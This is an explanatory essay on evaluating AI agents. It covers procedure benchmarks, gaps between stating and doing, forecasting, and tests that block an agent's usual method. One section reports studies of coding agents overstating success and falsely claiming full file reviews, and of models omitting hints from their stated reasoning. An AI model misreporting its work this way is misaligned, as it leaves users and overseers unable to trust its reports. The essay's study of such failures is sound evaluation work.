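Several benchmarks described with the words "protocol" or "procedure" test quite different abilities. SOPBench and SOP-Bench are separate projects, both named after standard operating procedures, which are an organisation's written instructions for routine work.

| Benchmark | What the agent receives | What it must produce | Grading |
|---|---|---|---|
| *BioProBench*, writing task | A question and the necessary steps | An ordered protocol | Similarity to a reference |
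| Sun and colleagues' benchmark | A question about an experiment | A protocol | Steps, order and wording against a reference |
| *BenchBench-Protocol* | A published protocol to adapt | A modified protocol | Weighted rubric |
| *LABBench2*, cloning task | A cloning goal | A protocol in a formal language | Programs |
| *SOPBench* | Written rules and tools | Actions | Programs based on the rules |
| *SOP-Bench* | A written procedure and tools | Actions and a final answer | Comparison with the correct answer |

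The scores on Sun and colleagues' benchmark are hard to interpret as evidence of knowledge. Thoth, with only eight billion parameters, had the highest average score, 52.1, while GPT-5 scored 32.8. But Sun and colleagues trained Thoth with a version of the same scoring method and on data built in a similar way. They note that reasoning models often wrote overly complex protocols, which will score lower when compared with a shorter reference, whether or not they would work. Their "executability" measures compare texts and don't involve carrying out the experiment.

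*BioProBench* has stronger checks on its questions. Five biologists with PhDs reviewed more than 55,000 of its roughly 556,000 items, and experts examined every item in the test set. Liu and colleagues found that ten models were good at general comprehension but did much worse when a task needed deep reasoning, exact quantities or awareness of safety. In the ordering task, the model must restore shuffled steps to their published sequence, so it may lose marks for a harmless change in order.

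The two business benchmarks give the agent its instructions, so never having seen the procedure can't explain a failure. *SOPBench* covers seven areas of customer service with 167 tools and more than 900 test cases. Of the 18 models tested, many of the strong ones passed only 30–50% of the cases, though these were models from early 2025. On *SOP-Bench*, which has 2,411 tasks, Claude 4 Opus in a ReAct scaffold had the best average, 72.4%. Its scores on individual procedures ranged from 27% for handling flagged content to 100% for registering patients.

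*SOP-Bench* doesn't score the individual steps, and Nandi and colleagues suggest that future work should measure planning and tool choice separately. Scores on *SOP-Bench* have also changed for reasons unrelated to the models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2 averaged 27% and 48% in the two scaffolds of the 2025 version, and 65.8% and 65.4% in the 2026 version, after the developers had revised the benchmark, added procedures and rebuilt one of the scaffolds.

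## Comparing stated procedures with actual performance

Benchmarks that score written procedures and benchmarks that score actions mostly use different tasks. To test whether an agent can do what it describes, an evaluator needs the agent's written procedure and several of its runs on the same tasks.

### The paired design

Suppose the shop has 100 refund test cases. For each case, the evaluator opens a new conversation with the agent's tools turned off, gives the agent the customer's request and the documents it would have at work, and asks how it would handle the case. The agent then handles the case five times in the test shop, in separate conversations where it can't see its earlier answer.

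One grader scores the statements against the reference procedure without seeing the runs, and another grades the runs without seeing the statements. A grader who knows that the customer got the money will tend to read a vague "confirm the details" as an identity check, which makes the two scores agree more than they should. The evaluator also decides beforehand what counts as a correct statement (say, every critical step in a permitted order) and what counts as doing the task (say, at least four successes in five runs).

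The results might look like this. The numbers are invented.

| | Done | Not done | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct procedure stated | 55 | 25 | 80 |
| Wrong or incomplete procedure stated | 8 | 12 | 20 |
| Total | 63 | 37 | 100 |

The agent can do 69% of the cases it describes correctly (55 of 80) and 40% of those it describes wrongly (8 of 20). The phi coefficient, which measures the correlation between two yes-or-no results, is

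φ = (55 × 12 − 25 × 8) / √(80 × 20 × 63 × 37) = 0.24

Phi is 0 when there is no relationship and 1 when the two results always match. Its highest possible value here is 0.65, because the agent described 80 cases correctly but performed only 63 correctly. The gap between 69% and 40% is uncertain because only 20 statements were wrong. The gap's 95% confidence interval runs from about 5 percentage points to more than 50.

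Random variation between runs weakens the correlation further. If an agent's true success rate on a case is 80%, it will succeed in at least four of five runs only 74% of the time, so some cases end up in the wrong column. More runs reduce this problem, and the evaluator can also compare average success rates without using a threshold.

| Result | What it suggests | What to check next |
|---|---|---|
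| Stated and done (55) | The agent probably has a working method, though perhaps not the one it stated | Compare the statement with the trajectories, then change a condition that would make the stated method and the actual one give different results |
| Stated but not done (25) | It can't execute a step, makes slips on long tasks, or has a faulty tool | Find where the runs first depart from the statement and test that step alone |
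| Done but not stated (8) | It left out something it does routinely, used a different method, or succeeded through luck or a shortcut | Ask again in other words, read the trajectories and vary the case |
| Neither (12) | It has no method or lacks a fact, or the case is faulty | Run the reference solution, then supply the correct procedure and repeat the runs |

The 55 apparent successes need checking too. An agent may correctly state that it should check the purchase date but never open the order, and still pass because the test shop blocks late refunds.

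Li, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *From Knowing to Acting*, ran a similar comparison on 1,076 tasks. They asked models which tools each task required without letting them use any, then let them work freely and recorded the tools they used. Some tasks, such as translation, needed no tools. GPT-5 recognised this in 94% of those tasks but used no tools in only 59%, so in at least 35% it used a tool it had judged unnecessary. GPT-4o showed the opposite pattern, correctly judging that no tool was needed in 24% of those tasks but using none in 46%.

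Calling an unnecessary tool is often harmless. Whether a tool is necessary may also depend on the model, so *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use* (2026) defines necessity by what each model can do without the tool. It still finds that most mismatches between needing a tool and calling it arise in the step from recognising the need to acting on it.

### Stating without doing

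Ryle's student could accept a rule of logic without being able to use it. Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, tested seven models for a similar gap. They asked each model to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, such as slant rhyme and the sunk cost fallacy, and 94.2% of the definitions were correct. When the models had to use the concepts they had defined correctly, they failed 40% of the questions that asked them to write an example and 40% of those that asked them to edit one.

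In a third type of question, models had to decide whether an example fitted the concept. They got about 28% of these questions wrong. The published failure rate is 55% because the researchers rescaled it so that guessing would give a failure rate of 100%.

In one case, GPT-4o explained an ABAB rhyme scheme correctly, completed a poem with a word that didn't rhyme, and then recognised that the word didn't rhyme. Mancoridis and colleagues argue that exams work on people because people misunderstand things in a limited number of ways. Someone who thinks a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables will get both the definition and the poems wrong. If models make errors that no person would make, a correct definition is much weaker evidence that they understand the concept.

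This argument seems right, and it is a good reason not to assess an agent with a job interview designed for people. But the study had no human comparison group. Its claim that people who understood the concepts wouldn't make these mistakes rests on examples, and many people can define a Shakespearean sonnet but can't write one. The study also tested models from 2025 or earlier, and it tested them on concepts rather than procedures.

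The knowing-doing gap is the failure to act on what one knows. *LLMs are Greedy Agents* (Schmied, Bornschein et al., 2025) studied it with bandit tasks, in which an agent repeatedly chooses between options with unknown rewards. A good strategy sometimes tries an option the agent knows little about. According to a later summary in *STOCKTAKE* (Deb and Krishnan, 2026), the models gave a correct rationale for 87% of decisions but still chose the option with the best rewards so far over the one they had just worked out was optimal. Further training on the models' own reasoning narrowed the gap.

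*PaperGuide* (2026) used a similar test on two small models. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct identified the best option in 13.7% of steps and chose it in 41.6% of those. For a version trained to read research papers, the figures were 16.5% and 50.3%. Both models failed to choose the best option about half the time after identifying it, but their larger problem was that they rarely identified it.

In medicine, the gap seems smaller. *A collective capability boundary in frontier large language models* (2026) tested models on cancer treatment decisions. The models mentioned the correct next step in their reasoning but left it out of their final decision in 3.1–9.1% of items, depending on the model. This often happened when the guidelines allowed several treatments and the model asked for more information instead of choosing one. Some of these cases may be indecision, since mentioning a treatment is weaker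 than recommending it.

### When the model already has the algorithm

If a model is given the complete method for a task and still fails, the failure can't be due to not knowing one. *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh et al., 2025) reports this test with the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks to another peg, one at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for n disks takes 2^n − 1 moves, so 8 disks take 255 moves and 10 take 1,023. Reasoning models began to fail at about 8 disks, and they failed at about the same point when the prompt included the algorithm.

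In *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, Lawsen (2025) replied that the test measured how much a model would write. Some models stopped partway and wrote that they were doing so to keep the answer from getting too long. When Lawsen asked for a program that would solve the puzzle with 15 disks, several models wrote one with very high accuracy, although he ran only a few trials. He also pointed out that a second puzzle in the study, about crossing a river, had no solution at the larger sizes, where the models had failed.

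Lawsen was right about the river puzzle. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues, 2025) repeated the test with only solvable versions, and Gemini 2.5 Pro solved cases with 100 pairs of travellers. His explanation of the Hanoi failures is less convincing. By his own calculation, the models should have had room to write out solutions for 12 or 13 disks. The same paper also asked Gemini for only a few moves at a time, which keeps each answer short, and it still struggled at about eight disks. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) tested up to eight disks and found that none of the answers were cut short.

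A model that can state a procedure may fail to carry it out simply because small mistakes add up. A model that gets 99.9% of moves right has a 77% chance of completing 255 moves without an error and a 36% chance of completing 1,023. *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) gave models an explicit rule for choosing each move. Their accuracy still collapsed as the number of moves grew, and the pattern fits a build-up of small random errors better than a breakdown in reasoning.

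If this is correct, checking each step should help a lot. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) split the 20-disk puzzle, which takes just over a million moves, into single steps. The system asked for each move repeatedly until one answer was far enough ahead of the others, and discarded responses that showed warning signs.

The errors may not be independent, though. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) looks at self-conditioning, in which a model's earlier mistakes make later ones more likely. It estimates that about 20% of failures on GAIA, and 33% and 48% on two other agent benchmarks, resemble self-conditioning. An evaluator could test for this by restarting an agent from a correct intermediate state and checking whether it then finishes the task.

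*LEAD* (2026) has the model write down the state of the puzzle after each move. A wrong move means the model chose badly, while a right move followed by a wrong recorded state means it lost track. The same method would work for refunds, where an agent might issue the right payment and then record the ticket as unpaid.

A model that can write a correct program for the Tower of Hanoi but can't list a thousand moves can still solve the puzzle if it can run the program. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) recommends this as a way around the knowing-doing gap. Whether the model "really" knows how to solve the puzzle then matters less than whether its scaffold includes an interpreter. A scaffold can also introduce a gap that the model alone doesn't have, which is probably what happened to Qwen3.6-Plus in the tests by Tian and colleagues.

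### Misreading a situation or mishandling it

*STOCKTAKE* tests whether agents can manage an electronics importer's supply for 26 weeks. Six hidden factors affect costs: demand, the supplier's health, freight prices, port congestion, product quality and whether a canal is open. The agent sees only noisy symptoms of these, such as how long ships wait for a berth. It places an order each week and must write down its reasons, so each run contains 26 statements of how the agent interprets the situation.

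Deb and Krishnan compare the agent's costs with those of two simple programs. One orders enough each week to reach a fixed stock level and ignores the symptoms. The other, the reference program, uses the symptoms to update its probabilities for each hidden factor, then simulates about 200 possible futures and chooses the cheapest action. The agent's skill score is

skill = (cost of ignoring symptoms − agent's cost) / (cost of ignoring symptoms − reference program's cost)

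In one 26-week history, ignoring the symptoms cost $9,101, the reference program spent $6,932, and Claude Sonnet 5 spent $8,539, which gives it a skill score of 0.26. The reference program sees only what the agent sees, so hidden information can't explain an agent's worse result. The comparison is still slightly unfair, because the program knows the exact probabilities behind the simulation, while the agent gets only a description in words.

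| Model | Hidden problems it named | Skill | Correctly diagnosed weeks in which stock ran out |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 88% | 0.62 | 26% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 88% | 0.49 | 34% |
| Grok 4.5 | 87% | −0.13 | 24% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 84% | −0.23 | 26% |

All four models noticed most of the problems, usually in the week each one began. But on average, Grok and DeepSeek did worse than the program that ignored the symptoms.

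Claude Sonnet 5 and DeepSeek made opposite kinds of mistakes. In one run, Claude Sonnet 5 correctly diagnosed a congested port. Later, after two weeks with no stock, it ordered nothing because it had 104 units in transit, even though they were stuck behind the port. In another run, DeepSeek correctly diagnosed a canal closure that lasted two weeks. It paid for air freight, fixed its shipping rate for four weeks and ordered 80 units on top of the 117 already in transit, when customers were buying about 20 a week.

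The last column of the table is a poor measure of the knowing-doing gap. DeepSeek and Grok rarely ran out of stock, apparently because they spent too much on avoiding it. All four models ran out more often in the bad weeks they diagnosed than in the bad weeks they missed (34% compared with 19% for Claude Sonnet 5), probably because the worst weeks are the easiest to notice. The skill scores are better evidence, although each model ran only once on each of the 50 histories.

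Another problem with calling this a gap between knowing and doing is that an agent can know that the port is congested without knowing how to respond. During a long period of congestion, the cheapest response is to keep ordering so that the goods arrive as the port clears, though Deb and Krishnan acknowledge that stopping is more intuitive. If Claude Sonnet 5 believed that stopping was right, it acted on a false belief about the method. The benchmark can distinguish misreading a situation from mishandling it, but it can't show whether an agent that mishandles it doesn't know the remedy or fails to use it. A paired test could show this by also asking the agent how an importer should order during eight weeks of congestion.

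Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, searched a model's internal activity for information that it didn't use when acting. They recorded 200 runs of gpt-oss-20b in a simple grid world with a fixed layout and estimated the model's beliefs from its internal activity and its preferences from its choices. They then calculated the gap between each move and the best available move, given those beliefs and preferences. The average gap was 0.467 when the model had to move immediately and 0.268 when it could reason first. In three failures described in detail, the model correctly reported that a direction was blocked and then chose that direction.

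The estimate of the model's preferences is weak. When the model reasoned before moving, the estimate predicted only 45.2% of its moves on new cases, while guessing among the four directions would get about 25%. The examples of blocked moves are more persuasive than the size of the gap.

The evidence from 2026 suggests that newer models still sometimes diagnose a problem correctly but fail to act well on the diagnosis, particularly in long tasks. It doesn't show that they still fail the older tests of definitions and puzzles, so an evaluator should run those tests on an agent before assuming it would fail them.

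### Doing without accurately stating

A model can perform a task correctly but describe its method wrongly. The best-known example comes from Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), which traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One pathway estimated the size of the answer, while another used the final digits, 6 and 9, to determine that the answer ends in 5. Together they produced 95. But when the researchers asked the model how it got the answer, it described the method taught in schools: add 6 and 9, carry the 1, then add the tens.

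The model's explanation of how it adds doesn't match the computation the researchers traced, although they used a simplified copy of the model, which may miss some of what happens in the original. The model probably learned to add by predicting correct sums and to explain addition from people's explanations.

The stated method is still a correct way to add, so a grader would mark both it and the sum as correct. The case would then count among the 55 in the table, even though the agent didn't use the method it stated. This matters little for addition, but it could matter a lot for refunds, because the stated and actual methods may give different answers when a customer has paid in two instalments.

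Models also leave out things that influenced their answers. In one kind of test, researchers add a hint to a question, find the cases in which the hint changed the answer, and check whether the model's written reasoning mentions it. *Lie to Me* (2026) found that DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged the hint in 74.8% of cases, while an earlier study by Chen and colleagues reported 39%. The newer study used more explicit hints and a looser definition of acknowledgement, and the model may have changed between the studies. The true rate is therefore uncertain, but in both studies the model often failed to mention the hint.

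Written reasoning can also continue after the model has made its choice. Okcu and colleagues interrupted gpt-oss-20b as it reasoned and forced it to choose a move. Its preference stopped changing about halfway through the reasoning in the median case, and typically hundreds of tokens before the model stated a decision. An evaluator who reads only the last paragraph of an agent's reasoning may therefore be reading a justification for a choice the agent had already made.

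### Reports of finished work

An agent should find it easier to report accurately what it has just done than to explain its internal workings, because it can usually still see the record of its actions. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) compared 435 reports from real programming sessions with what the agents had done, and found that 162 (37%) contained at least one claim that the record contradicted or didn't support. Unsupported claims may still be true, so 37% isn't the share of reports containing a falsehood.

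The study also examined 339 such claims that agents admitted were wrong after a user objected. About 69% overstated success. In one session, an agent changed the code that sets up a database and reported that the missing tables would now exist. The user restarted the server and got the same errors, because the new code discarded every instruction it was supposed to run. Fixing a problem like this took an average of 4.3 more messages from the user and about 13 minutes of the agent's time.

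Cases where users objected are a biased sample, because users don't notice every false claim. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, tested agents' reports under controlled conditions. They asked agents built on 12 models to review collections of files, such as the code for a billing service, and report how they had scoped the review. Every collection was small enough for the model to read in full. A file counted as covered if the agent saw even one line that appeared in no other file.

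| Outcome | Runs | Share of all 1,140 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Covered every file | 366 | 32.1% |
| Missed files and admitted it | 152 | 13.3% |
| Missed files and didn't mention it | 213 | 18.7% |
| Missed files and claimed full coverage | 409 | 35.9% |

Of the 774 incomplete reviews, 80% were misleading, either because the agent claimed to have covered everything or because it didn't mention the gap. The rate ranged from 59% for Claude Opus 5 to 96% for GPT-5.6-luna. The type of misleading review also varied by model. Grok-4.6 falsely claimed full coverage in only 10% of its incomplete reviews but didn't mention the gap in 66%.

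Skipping files isn't always a mistake, because a good reviewer may search for what matters instead of reading everything. But the researchers had planted defects in the files, and agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed them about 1.8 times as often as agents that covered every file. A person who relied on these false reports could have been misled about the defects as well as the number of files reviewed.

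Admissions of failure seem much more trustworthy than claims of success. *AgentSWE* (2026), which has coding agents build other agents, compared the coding agents' final reports with the record. The record contradicted nine reports, all of which claimed completion. None of the 21 reports that admitted failure or partial completion was contradicted, though with so few, the true rate of false admissions could still be as high as 13%. The shop could therefore save effort by sending any refund that the agent reports as failed straight to a person and checking the payment records only for the rest.

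Software can do some of the checking. Yang and colleagues used GPT-6 Astra to build a detector that compares each claim in a report with the record. It scored 93% on a measure that averages accuracy on faithful and unfaithful reports. The same model scored about 13 points lower when it was simply asked to find unfaithful claims.

### Forecasting success

Evaluators can also ask an agent, before it starts, how likely it is to succeed. A shop could use accurate forecasts to decide which refunds a person should handle instead of the agent.

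An agent's forecasts are calibrated if they match how often it succeeds, so that it passes about 70% of the tasks it gives a 70% chance of passing. Discrimination is the ability to give higher forecasts to tasks the agent will pass than to tasks it will fail. A common measure of discrimination is the probability that a randomly chosen passed task had a higher forecast than a randomly chosen failed one, counting ties as half. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

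The Brier score combines the two. It is the average of (p − o)², where p is the forecast and o is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, so lower is better. (Princeton's tracker reverses the scale.) Suppose three agents each attempt ten refunds and succeed at six:

| Forecasts | Average forecast | Discrimination | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% for every refund | 60% | 0.5 | 0.24 |
| 90% for every refund | 90% | 0.5 | 0.33 |
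| 90% for the six successes, 70% for the four failures | 82% | 1 | 0.20 |

The agent that always forecasts 60% is perfectly calibrated on average, but its forecasts can't help the shop decide which refunds to hand to a person. The last agent is overconfident, but the shop could avoid all failures by handing over every refund with a forecast below 80%. Poor calibration is also easier to fix, because once the shop knows that this agent fails when it forecasts 70%, it can adjust the number. No adjustment can separate refunds that all have the same forecast.

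That makes the Princeton results somewhat discouraging, since agents' confidence has become better calibrated but is still a poor predictor of which tasks they will fail. Ten refunds are far too few to judge calibration. The evaluator should collect forecasts on many tasks, run each task several times, and keep the forecast separate from any plan, because writing the plan may change the result.

### When someone else follows the advice

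A written procedure can also fail to help the person who reads it. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) reports a randomised trial of 153 people with little laboratory experience. One group could use AI models and the internet, while the other could use only the internet. The researchers measured how many people in each group completed a series of laboratory tasks.

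In the group with AI, 5.2% completed the whole series, compared with 6.6% of the group without it. The groups were about the same size, and these rates correspond to four people and five people. The difference could easily be due to chance, and the data are compatible with AI help lowering the completion rate by about 9 percentage points or raising it by about 6. The AI group also did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks, so the trial doesn't show that the help was useless.

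The trial does show that a model that can answer questions about laboratory work won't necessarily enable a novice to do it. People may ask the wrong question, misread a correct answer or lack manual skill. The results don't show how much of the difficulty came from the advice itself, and the trial used models from mid-2025. A shop could similarly measure whether new employees process refunds correctly with the agent's help, instead of assuming they will because its instructions look right.

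### What a statement adds to a set of runs

In the invented table, the agent can do 63% of the cases. The probability that it can do a case rises to 69% if it states the correct procedure and falls to 40% if it states a wrong one. A wrong statement shifts the probability more because the agent usually states the correct procedure.

A single run provides more evidence than a correct statement of the procedure. Suppose the agent succeeds in 90% of runs on the cases it can do and 20% on the others. One success raises the probability that it can do a particular case from 63% to 88%, and one failure lowers it from 63% to 18%. After five successes in five runs, a correct statement adds almost no further evidence.

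An agent's stated procedures are more useful for cases and methods that the runs didn't include, where they are mainly an easy way to choose the next test.

The evaluator can also test whether the agent's stated procedures predict anything that its runs don't. They could change the conditions of the 63 cases the agent can do, for example by adding an expired card or renaming a field. If the agent copes with a larger share of the 55 cases it described correctly than of the 8 it didn't, its statements help predict how well its methods transfer, beyond what the runs showed. The evaluator should compare cases of similar difficulty, because easy cases are easier both to describe and to adapt to. Eight cases are too few for a reliable comparison, so the evaluator would need to start with several hundred.

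## Testing for more than one working method

Adding an expired card to a refund case rules out the agent's usual method, so the agent needs another one. Whether a shop should require a second method depends on how often the usual one is unavailable and what happens when it is. Logicians can describe precisely when one method is enough.

### One plan for every starting state

Wang (2016), in *A logic of goal-directed knowing how*, gives the example of someone who lives in Amsterdam. If you ask him whether he knows how to get to the airport, he will probably say yes. If you then tell him that a strike has stopped all public transport, he may say that in that case he doesn't know. His first answer assumed that the trains were running. Wang makes such assumptions explicit by writing

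Kh(ψ, φ)

for "the agent knows how to achieve φ, given ψ". Here φ is the goal and ψ is a condition on the starting state. The claim is true if there is one fixed sequence of actions that the agent can always carry out to the end, and that always reaches the goal, from every state in which ψ holds. The condition needn't hold at the moment, so a baker who has run out of sugar still knows how to bake a cake given the ingredients.

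The same sequence has to work from all the states, so having a different working sequence for each state isn't enough. Wang imagines a doctor with two medicines for a symptom that has two possible causes. Each medicine cures patients with one cause and kills patients with the other. The doctor could cure a patient if she were told the cause, but she doesn't know how to cure the patient if she knows only the symptom.

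An agent that has to restore a shop's damaged database could be in the doctor's position. Suppose a program backs up the database every night and then deletes the old transaction log, a record of every change ever made to the database, unless the backup is corrupt. The agent has two tools, and both start by erasing the database. "Restore" then loads the backup and adds today's changes, while "Rebuild" replays whatever is in the log.

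| Tool | Backup intact, old log deleted | Backup corrupt, full log kept |
|---|---|---|
| Restore | Database recovered | Database full of corrupt records |
| Rebuild | Only today's changes recovered | Database recovered |

Because each tool erases the result of the one before, only the last tool in a sequence matters. A sequence that ends with "restore" fails if the backup is corrupt, and one that ends with "rebuild" fails if it is intact, so no fixed sequence works from both states. In Wang's notation, Kh(intact, recovered) and Kh(corrupt, recovered) are both true, but Kh(intact or corrupt, recovered) is false. An agent that always restores from the backup will pass any test in which the backup is intact.

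Checking the backup first helps only if later steps can depend on the result, which they can't in a fixed sequence. *Strategically Knowing How* (Fervari, Herzig et al., 2017) therefore uses branching plans, which choose each action according to what the agent knows at that point. In its example, a doctor wants to relieve a patient's pain but doesn't know whether the patient has an allergy. If there is no allergy, pills will work and surgery isn't an option. If there is one, surgery will work but the pills may not. A doctor who can test for the allergy and then choose the treatment does know how to relieve the pain.

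Fervari and colleagues also require every possible course of the plan to end after finitely many steps, with the agent knowing it has reached the goal. An agent that would retry a broken tool forever fails this requirement, and so does one that gets the refund through but can't tell that it did.

Li and Wang (2021), in *Knowing How to Plan*, write branching plans much like computer code. For the database, a first attempt might be:

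check the backup; if K(intact) then restore, else rebuild

K means that the agent knows what is in the brackets. This plan works as long as the check does. If the check crashes, the agent doesn't know that the backup is intact, so it follows the "else" branch and may rebuild from a log that covers only today. There is also a third possible state, in which the backup was intact when the program deleted the log but has become corrupt since. Neither tool can recover the database then. A safer plan is:

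check the backup and the log; if K(backup intact) then restore, else if K(log complete) then rebuild, else stop and call for help

### How high stakes change the standard

A logician would count the whole database plan as one plan, although it contains two methods. An evaluator needs to know whether the agent can handle the starting states it will meet, and counting methods is only a means of finding out. One correct method, which is all the mention-some standard requires, is enough when it works from all those states, or when failures do little harm and are easy for someone else to fix.

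Suppose a shop makes 10,000 card refunds a year and 2% of the cards have expired. If an agent has no fallback method and hands these cases to an employee at a cost of $4 each, the shop pays $800 a year. Now suppose the shop has to recover its database once a year, the backup is corrupt 2% of the time, and losing the records would cost $2 million. If the agent can only restore from the backup, the expected loss is $40,000 a year. The usual method is unavailable 2% of the time in both cases, but lacking a fallback costs 50 times as much in the second. The expected loss also understates the problem if losing the records once would close the shop.

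Higher stakes therefore move the standard towards mention-all, but the agent still doesn't need to know every method. The evaluator can list the possible starting states, cross out those in which failure would be acceptable, and check that the agent has a working method for each of the rest. A second command that loads the same backup adds very little, because it also fails if the backup is corrupt, but rebuilding from the log is worth requiring because it doesn't need the backup.

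### The anaesthetist's fallback plans

Anaesthetists have thought about this for a long time. Before many operations, they pass a tube into the unconscious patient's windpipe. If this unexpectedly proves difficult, the patient may run out of oxygen within minutes. The current British guidance, *Difficult Airway Society 2025 guidelines for management of unanticipated difficult tracheal intubation* (2025), sets out four plans in a fixed order:

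- **Plan A:** pass a tube into the windpipe.
- **Plan B:** deliver oxygen through a device that sits above the vocal cords.
- **Plan C:** deliver oxygen through a facemask.
- **Plan D:** cut an emergency airway in the front of the neck.

A Plan B is of little use if the team never switches to it, and reviews of airway accidents often describe teams persisting with one technique. *Guidelines for the management of tracheal intubation in critically ill adults* therefore emphasises limiting the number of attempts and recognising failure promptly. *Difficult Airway Management in the Intensive Care Unit*, a review that predates the 2025 guidelines, gives three attempts as the usual limit for Plan A and recommends calling for help after the first one fails. Under the Vortex approach, described in *Recent trends in airway management*, the team must create an airway through the front of the neck if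 one best effort at each of the three non-surgical techniques has failed.

The team also needs a reliable way to tell whether a plan has worked. The 2025 guidelines recommend confirming success with capnography, which measures the carbon dioxide in the patient's breath, so nobody has to rely on the impression that the tube went in. Similarly, a refund agent can check the payment record instead of trusting the tool's success message.

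When to stop depends on what will happen if nobody acts. Under Plan C, the team may be able to wake the patient, according to *Airway Management in the ICU and Emergency Department in Resource-Limited Settings*. Waking the patient abandons the original goal but leaves the patient safe. If the team can't get oxygen in by any other route, stopping would be fatal, so it has to go on to Plan D. Stopping is usually safer for an agent with a damaged database, because doing nothing preserves whatever is left, while a last attempt could destroy it.

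Calling for help is also a skill. Li and Wang describe a doctor whose hospital has the only suitable scanner, and a specialist in another city who can interpret the scan and treat the patient. Neither knows how to cure the patient alone, but the first doctor knows how to put the specialist in a position to do it. Li and Wang write this as Kh₁Kh₂φ, meaning that agent 1 knows how to bring it about that agent 2 knows how to achieve φ. An agent that hands over a refund should give the employee what they need to finish it, including the order number and a record of what the agent has already tried. An agent that erases the only complete log before calling for help has also failed to hand the task over properly.

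*DAS AirDrills* (Madden, Morley and Dua, 2025) describes exercises of 15 to 20 minutes in which anaesthetic teams talk through an emergency without a dummy patient and practise saying "Failed intubation declared" aloud. The drills concentrate on communication, escalation and moving between plans, and leave technical skill to other training. Evaluators should likewise test switching between methods separately, because an agent may be able to carry out both of its methods when told to, yet never switch from one to the other.

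### Blocking the usual method

To find out whether an agent has a fallback and will use it, the evaluator can take away the method it normally relies on:

1. Run the task about 20 times with everything working. In the trajectories of the successful runs, find the action that most often delivered the result, and treat it as the usual method.
2. List the other methods the agent is allowed to use, and confirm with a reference solution that at least one still works when the usual method doesn't.
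3. Block the method itself and not just one tool. If the agent can also pay a card refund through the shop's admin page, block that route too.
4. Run the task under four conditions, in random order: nothing blocked, the usual method failing once and then working, the usual method blocked throughout, and every permitted method blocked.
5. Make some of the failures silent, so that the tool reports success but no money moves.

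The single-failure condition tests whether the agent gives up on a good method too soon. The unblocked runs show how often it switches methods for no reason.

| What to score | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Does the agent notice the failure? | It reports the error, or checks the payment record and finds no payment |
| Does it switch? | It tries another permitted method after a reasonable number of attempts |
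| Does it reach the goal? | The customer has received the right amount |
| Does it avoid damage? | It made no second payment, skipped no identity check and erased nothing it might need |
| Does it stop when nothing works? | It makes no further attempts, reports the failure honestly and hands over what a person needs |

Suppose that in 100 runs with the usual method blocked, the agent notices the failure in 90, switches to another method in 70 and gets the money to the customer in 56, but skips the identity check in 6 of those 56. The agent therefore completes the task safely in half the runs. Most of the other runs fail after the agent notices the problem but before it gets the money to the customer.

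To find out why, the evaluator can rerun the failed cases and tell the agent at the start that card refunds are unavailable. If the agent then makes the refund by bank transfer, it has a fallback but is bad at switching to it. If it still fails, it probably has no working fallback. The evaluator can then supply the steps to see whether the agent can follow them.

The evaluator can also block the bank transfer once the agent has switched to it, then block each new method the agent tries until it stops or runs out of permitted methods. This shows how many methods the agent can use in practice.

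### Benchmarks of failure and recovery

No published benchmark seems to test this directly by identifying an agent's usual method and then blocking it. *Bench2Robust* (2026) comes closest. It adds tool failures to existing benchmarks and puts each episode in one of three scenarios: retrying can succeed; the primary path stays blocked and the agent has to switch to an equivalent tool; or every workable path is blocked and the agent should escalate. These scenarios correspond well to the conditions above, and *Bench2Robust* reports a broad gap in robustness across models and types of failure. But a benchmark's primary path may not be the one a particular agent prefers, and if the agent already uses the alternative, blocking the primary path doesn't test whether it has a second method.

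In *Hell or High Water*, Wang, Hager and colleagues (2025) gave agents a library of more than 4,000 functions and made some of them unavailable partway through a task, while ensuring that the task could still be solved. An agent with good fallback methods should have done as well as before, but the agents struggled to form and carry out backup plans. Some may have been able to use a substitute but failed to find it among so many functions.

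*Agent Planning Benchmark* (2026) classifies how agents respond when a tool breaks. The best response is to switch to a designated substitute, which Gemini 3 Pro and a large Qwen3-VL model did more than 77% of the time. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash did so less than 45% of the time. GPT-4o often used some other tool for a different action, and Gemini 2.5 Flash often retried the broken one. Newer models may do better. The benchmark accepts only one substitute as correct, whereas a shop might accept several.

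Stopping is the hardest behaviour to score. *AgentAbstain* (2026) has clear criteria for cases in which a necessary tool fails and no alternative exists. The agent should report the failure and say it can't finish, or label the parts of its output it couldn't verify. It fails if it invents the missing information or presents the result of a workaround as complete. In *Bench2Robust*'s second scenario, however, the agent should use another tool, so the evaluator has to decide before the test which workarounds are legitimate.

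An agent's instructions can also change the test result. One prompt in *When Tools Fail* (2026) warns agents that tools may fail and tells them to stop and report the problem if no available approach can complete a required step. An evaluator should include such a warning only if the agent will also have it in actual use.

The scaffold may also handle failures before the model has to. *Same Error, Different Recovery* (2026), a study of whether agents retry, fix the problem or stop after a failed tool call, lists several frameworks that do this. Google's agent framework, for example, has a plugin that retries a failed tool up to three times and gives the model guidance on what went wrong. If the plugin is part of the agent being evaluated, its help counts toward the agent's ability, but the evaluator should include the scaffold's retries when judging whether the agent switched methods soon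 enough.

### Whether two methods fail together

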